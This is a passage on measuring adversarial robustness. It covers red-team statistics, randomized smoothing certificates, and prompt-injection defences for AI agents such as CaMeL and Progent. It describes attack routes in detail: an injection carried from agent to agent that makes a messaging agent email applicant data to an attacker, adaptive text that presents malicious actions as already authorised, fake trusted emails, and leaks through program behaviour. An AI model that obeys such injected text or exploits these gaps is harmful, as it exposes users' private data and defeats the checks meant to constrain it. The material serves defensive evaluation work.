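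An attacker can also make 1,000 attempts, which at a success rate of 0.3% would give a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that this chance is at most 5%, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

Benchmark tests are also rarely independent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 prompt-injection tests on each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 with no added defence. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. But the tests combine only 35 malicious goals with 97 ordinary tasks. If success depended entirely on the goal, there would in effect be 35 tests, and the bound would be about 8%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the result as general robustness, since stronger adaptive attacks might succeed.

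An attacker who learns from his failures does not have a fixed chance p of success on each attempt. His first 50 attempts may be almost hopeless and his 51st nearly certain to work, because the earlier ones showed him what the defence reacts to. In that case, each search counts as one trial. If testers organise 1,000 attempts as ten independent searches of 100 attempts each, and all ten fail, they have ten trials, and the upper bound on the success rate of such a search is 26%.

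Repetition can also help an attacker less than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive automated attacker. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100, so some goals evidently take many more attempts to achieve than others.

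However many trials testers run, the results don't cover attack methods they never tried. In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, the WildGuard filter blocked all 100 undisguised requests sent as text but none sent as pictures. The rule of three correctly put the upper bound on the filter's failure rate for text at about 3%, but that bound does not apply to an attacker who can send a picture.

### Tests that a weak defence would fail

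Surviving a test is informative if a weak defence would probably have failed it. Let w be the share of weak defences that a test breaks, and assume that a sound defence always passes. Passing then multiplies the odds that the defence is sound by

1 / (1 − w)

Suppose that one new defence in ten is sound, so the odds that a given defence is sound are 1 to 9. Surviving a static list of attacks that breaks 20% of weak defences multiplies those odds by 1.25, which raises the probability that the defence is sound from 10% to 12%. Surviving a red team that breaks 95% of weak defences instead multiplies the original odds by 20, which raises the probability to 69%.

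Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search, which gives a rough idea of how much surviving each test should raise the odds that a defence is robust. The search succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios, all of which people had managed to break. Surviving the search would therefore multiply the odds by about three. Surviving all the human entrants would raise them much more, but 29 scenarios are too few to estimate by how much.

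A weak defence is less likely to pass a test when the testers have skill, knowledge of the system, rewards and time. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system, which their own competition did not do. They also ask academics to try breaking their own defences by hand and to make them easy for others to query. Rewards matter because a volunteer with no stake in success may give up after an evening. A prize that pays only for full success can also put off people who expect to get halfway, so prizes should cover useful partial results too.

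The rule of three also applies to time spent attacking. If attackers succeed at a steady average rate but have no successes in T hours, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 3/T per hour. Participants in Anthropic's private bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours, which is compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours.

Testers seldom know how likely their red team is to break a weak defence, but they could estimate this by giving the team several defences with known weaknesses, mixed in with the new one, without saying which is which. If the team breaks nine of ten weak defences but fails against the new one, that failure is meaningful evidence of robustness. If it breaks only three, the evidence is weak. Even the best result of this kind shows only that a serious attempt failed, and Nasr and colleagues argue that empirical tests cannot prove a defence robust.

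### Randomized smoothing

A certificate supports a robustness claim with a proof instead of a search for attacks. Randomized smoothing, the most widely applicable method for image classifiers, works with a network of any size or design. The first version used a proof based on differential privacy, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tighter guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

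The method turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label a picture x, it makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and asks f to label them all. The smoothed classifier gives the label that f would choose most often:

g(x) = the most probable label of f(x + noise)

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label for every altered picture whose L2 distance from x is less than

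R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the noisy copies "cat", one is the easiest to turn against "cat" by moving the picture in a given direction. It has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. For this classifier, moving the picture by a distance d lowers the probability of "cat" to

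Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/0.5 )

where Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. At d = 0.3 this is 75%, so "cat" still wins. At d = 0.64 it is 50%, a tie. Every other classifier with the same starting probability does at least as well, so no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the smoothed label.

Random sampling is enough here because the samples are used only to estimate pA and pB, not to look for attacks, which it does poorly. The theorem then covers every change within the radius, including changes that no sample came near. Because pA and pB are estimated, there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong, which Cohen and colleagues limited to 0.1%. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to estimate its probability. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the safe estimate of pA is slightly below 0.9 and the radius shrinks to about 0.63.

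The number of copies also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the safe lower estimate of pA is 0.001^(1/n), which is the rule of three's formula with a 0.1% chance of error instead of 5%. For 100,000 copies, this limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. More noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

### What a certificate leaves out

The certified region is small compared with the changes many attacks make. An L2 distance of 0.64 lets an attacker change 100 pixel values by about 16 steps out of 255 each, or 1,000 values by about 5. An attacker who changes every value in a typical ImageNet picture equally can move each by less than half a step. The usual test on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller, permits 8 steps on every value, an L2 distance of up to 1.74, so a certificate with radius 0.64 doesn't cover all the changes that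 test allows.

A sticker changes an image by far more than the usual definition of an attack allows. If it covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of the 7,500 colour values by half the brightness range, the L2 distance is about 43. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) points out that this definition, which limits the size of the change, omits visible patches and attacks that replace the whole picture.

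A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign by more than the certified radius and the classifier labels it "speed limit", the altered picture can have its own certificate for that wrong label. Researchers avoid this problem in tests by reporting certified accuracy, which counts a picture only if its label is both correct and certified. This requires knowing the correct label, which isn't available to a car on the road.

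Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, even inside the radius, an attacker can make the two leading labels almost equally common, so that a practical version of the classifier, working from a limited sample, declines to answer. This may help an attacker as much as a wrong answer would, for example if a burglar is trying to get past a camera.

Researchers who work on certificates have warned that users may expect too much of these guarantees. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tells developers that a guarantee does not make a model safe to deploy or accurate on unfamiliar data. In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that practitioners still lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk.

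### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The guarantees have become much stronger since 2019, as this table of certified accuracy on ImageNet shows. The 2019 column uses the best noise level for each radius. The 2025 column uses one setting from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), whose method cleans the noisy picture with an image generator before classifying it.

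| L2 radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 0% |

The zeros probably come from the ceiling on the radius rather than worse robustness, since the same setting still certifies 56% of pictures at a radius of 1.5. Developers normally have to choose one noise level in advance and accept poor results at some radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise from picture to picture and reports good results at both small and large radii.

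Some recent figures look much higher because they use a different measure of distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values. At a radius of 3.0, an attacker who spreads the changes evenly can move each value by only a quarter of one brightness level. The method gains much of its speed by treating the network as linear near each picture. Its figures are strict guarantees only if the proof accounts for the error in that approximation.

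These certificates don't apply directly to chatbots, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. For AI agents, researchers have instead tried to guarantee how the system will handle hostile text.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request but never reads outside material. That material goes to a quarantined model, which cannot use any tools.

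Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise Monday's meeting notes and email the summary to Julie. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the result to Julie. Someone has hidden a line in the notes telling the agent to send them to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, but it can only return text, so Julie may get a useless summary. The program has no step that emails the outside address, and nothing in the notes can add one.

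An agent has what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity when its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside material can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows. For example, the user might ask for one reply if an invoice is overdue and another if it is paid.

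The plan alone does not protect the data that passes through it. If the user had asked the agent to email "whoever chaired the meeting", an attacker could have changed the chair's address in the notes. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy, and can refuse to send private notes to an address from an untrusted file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address as its example of what these checks should stop.

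This argument depends on correct labels, a suitable policy and software without relevant bugs. It doesn't depend on recognising an injection, so cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that no injection within its threat model succeeded, but that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

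*The Attacker Moves Second* broke twelve other defences but did not test CaMeL, because it left out designs of this kind. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also helped write that paper.

### When one agent instructs another

A guarantee for one agent can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL, with its optional security policies switched off, to protect three agents. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

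The database agent and the coordinator both treated the injected text as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary, including the injection, into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats all instructions from the coordinator as requests from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the injected line as part of the request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

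This weakness had little effect on the benchmark results. Across five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. All the remaining successes used the same route from one agent to the next, which an attacker who knew about it could target. A tester who saw only the 0.2% might have dismissed it as noise.

The repair gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against this version in 949 tests on each model. However, no attack succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.5 either, so this result is poor evidence that the repair works. The channel separation is better evidence, because it explains why the known attack route is closed and would also apply to injections outside the benchmark.

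Using only part of a design like CaMeL may give much less protection. *INFUSE* (2026) added a CaMeL-style check on an agent's commands, without the rest of the system, and found no clear drop in attack success over 200 test cases per model. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, and 200 cases could be too few to detect a modest improvement.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues use the term "out-of-band defence" for any system that, like CaMeL, enforces its limits with ordinary software outside the language model. They observe that developers have mostly tested these systems on static benchmarks, as they did with earlier defences that later failed. They propose a test in which the attacker knows the full policy and may optimise text against the defence, forge the labels that mark material as trusted, trick users into approving actions, and look for indirect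 leaks. Testers should measure successful attacks, completed tasks, extra computation and how often the system asks the user for approval.

They carried out a small part of this programme, on Progent rather than CaMeL. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent reads new material. The adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

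Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, served as the agent and also wrote Progent's rules. The researchers tested the first eight user tasks and all the malicious goals in each of three AgentDojo applications, and ran everything three times. The first three rows give attack success.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
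| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of user tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate is much weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack where it works better. Taking the more successful attack for each application gives an average of 4.8%, and trying both on every goal could only raise that figure. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the softer wording meant to influence the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. They did not run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, which would have shown whether the attack works even without Progent.

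The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same few cases. Slack has eight tasks and five malicious goals, which make 40 cases, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of about three cases per run. Workspace doesn't help the comparison because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

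The study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They say only that the result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat, and they list gradient attacks, stronger models and CaMeL itself as future work. The most important untested attack would use only actions that the rules already allow.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

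*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that corrupts the facts an agent relies on without changing the user's task. For example, an attacker formats part of an email's text so that the model mistakes it for a second email from a trusted colleague. The agent then does what the user asked, using false information.

They ran 108 such attacks on agents built with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Ordinary injections succeeded against the undefended agent only 0.2% of the time, but these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL without its security policies reduced this rate to 25.0%, and Progent reduced it to 22.2%. Adding CaMeL's normal policies lowered its rate only to 23.1%, because a bug dropped the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value. In its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, CaMeL stopped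 all 108 attacks, but the agent completed just 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

CaMeL with a working policy can therefore cover some corrupted data, at a high price. Other attacks remain outside its guarantee, as Narisetty and colleagues describe:

| Attack | Why it can still work |
|---|---|
| A document that produces a misleading summary | The harm is in the text, and no forbidden action takes place |
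| A user pastes in a stranger's text | The system treats everything the user supplies as trusted |
| A request for approval that looks routine | A tired user may agree to it |
| A leak through the program's behaviour | Whether the program stops with an error, for instance, can reveal a private fact |

CaMeL's designers themselves demonstrated two leaks of the last kind. A harder problem is that some useful tasks require outside text to influence the agent's actions. If a user says "read this email and do what my accountant asks", an agent that never lets the email shape its plan cannot complete the task.

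### The form of a bounded claim

A robustness claim that others can test should begin with the threat model, then state how much effort the defence withstood, in attempts, hours or money, and how skilled the attackers were. It should also give the date of the test, because attacks improve, and the version tested, because an update can weaken a defence. A claim about an agent should also name the tools and policies in use, since CaMeL's results changed substantially with its settings.

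The claim should end with a condition for withdrawing it, written before the test. Without one, a developer can always describe a new attack as unrealistic or a successful one as minor. The condition should also specify who decides whether an attack has met it.

What would refute a robustness claim depends on the evidence behind it. If a developer claims that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time, one success does not refute the claim, but a rate clearly above 1% does. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that no outside text can add an action to an agent's plan. When Choi and colleagues found the bug in CaMeL's labels, they refuted a claim about that version of the software, but the argument for the design still stood. The developer can restore the claim about the software by fixing the bug and testing again.

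MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences in the 2025 re-test, shows what the difference in wording would mean in practice. The title of the paper that introduced it calls it "a secure foundation LLM against prompt injection attacks". The paper reported that 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded. A claim that fits this evidence might read as follows, with invented conditions for withdrawal:

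> In July 2025, AgentDojo's standard attack achieved 2% of its malicious goals against the version of MetaSecAlign released that month. The attacker could only plant text in material that the agent reads and used a fixed template, so the result does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. We will withdraw this claim if an independent team repeats the test on the same version and finds a success rate above 10%. We will stop recommending the model as a defence against injections if an adaptive attacker achieves more than 10% of the goals with at most 100 queries per goal.

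In the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, the standard attack succeeded 5% of the time, so the claim about that attack would have stood. Their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time, usually well within 100 queries, so the developers would have had to withdraw the recommendation.
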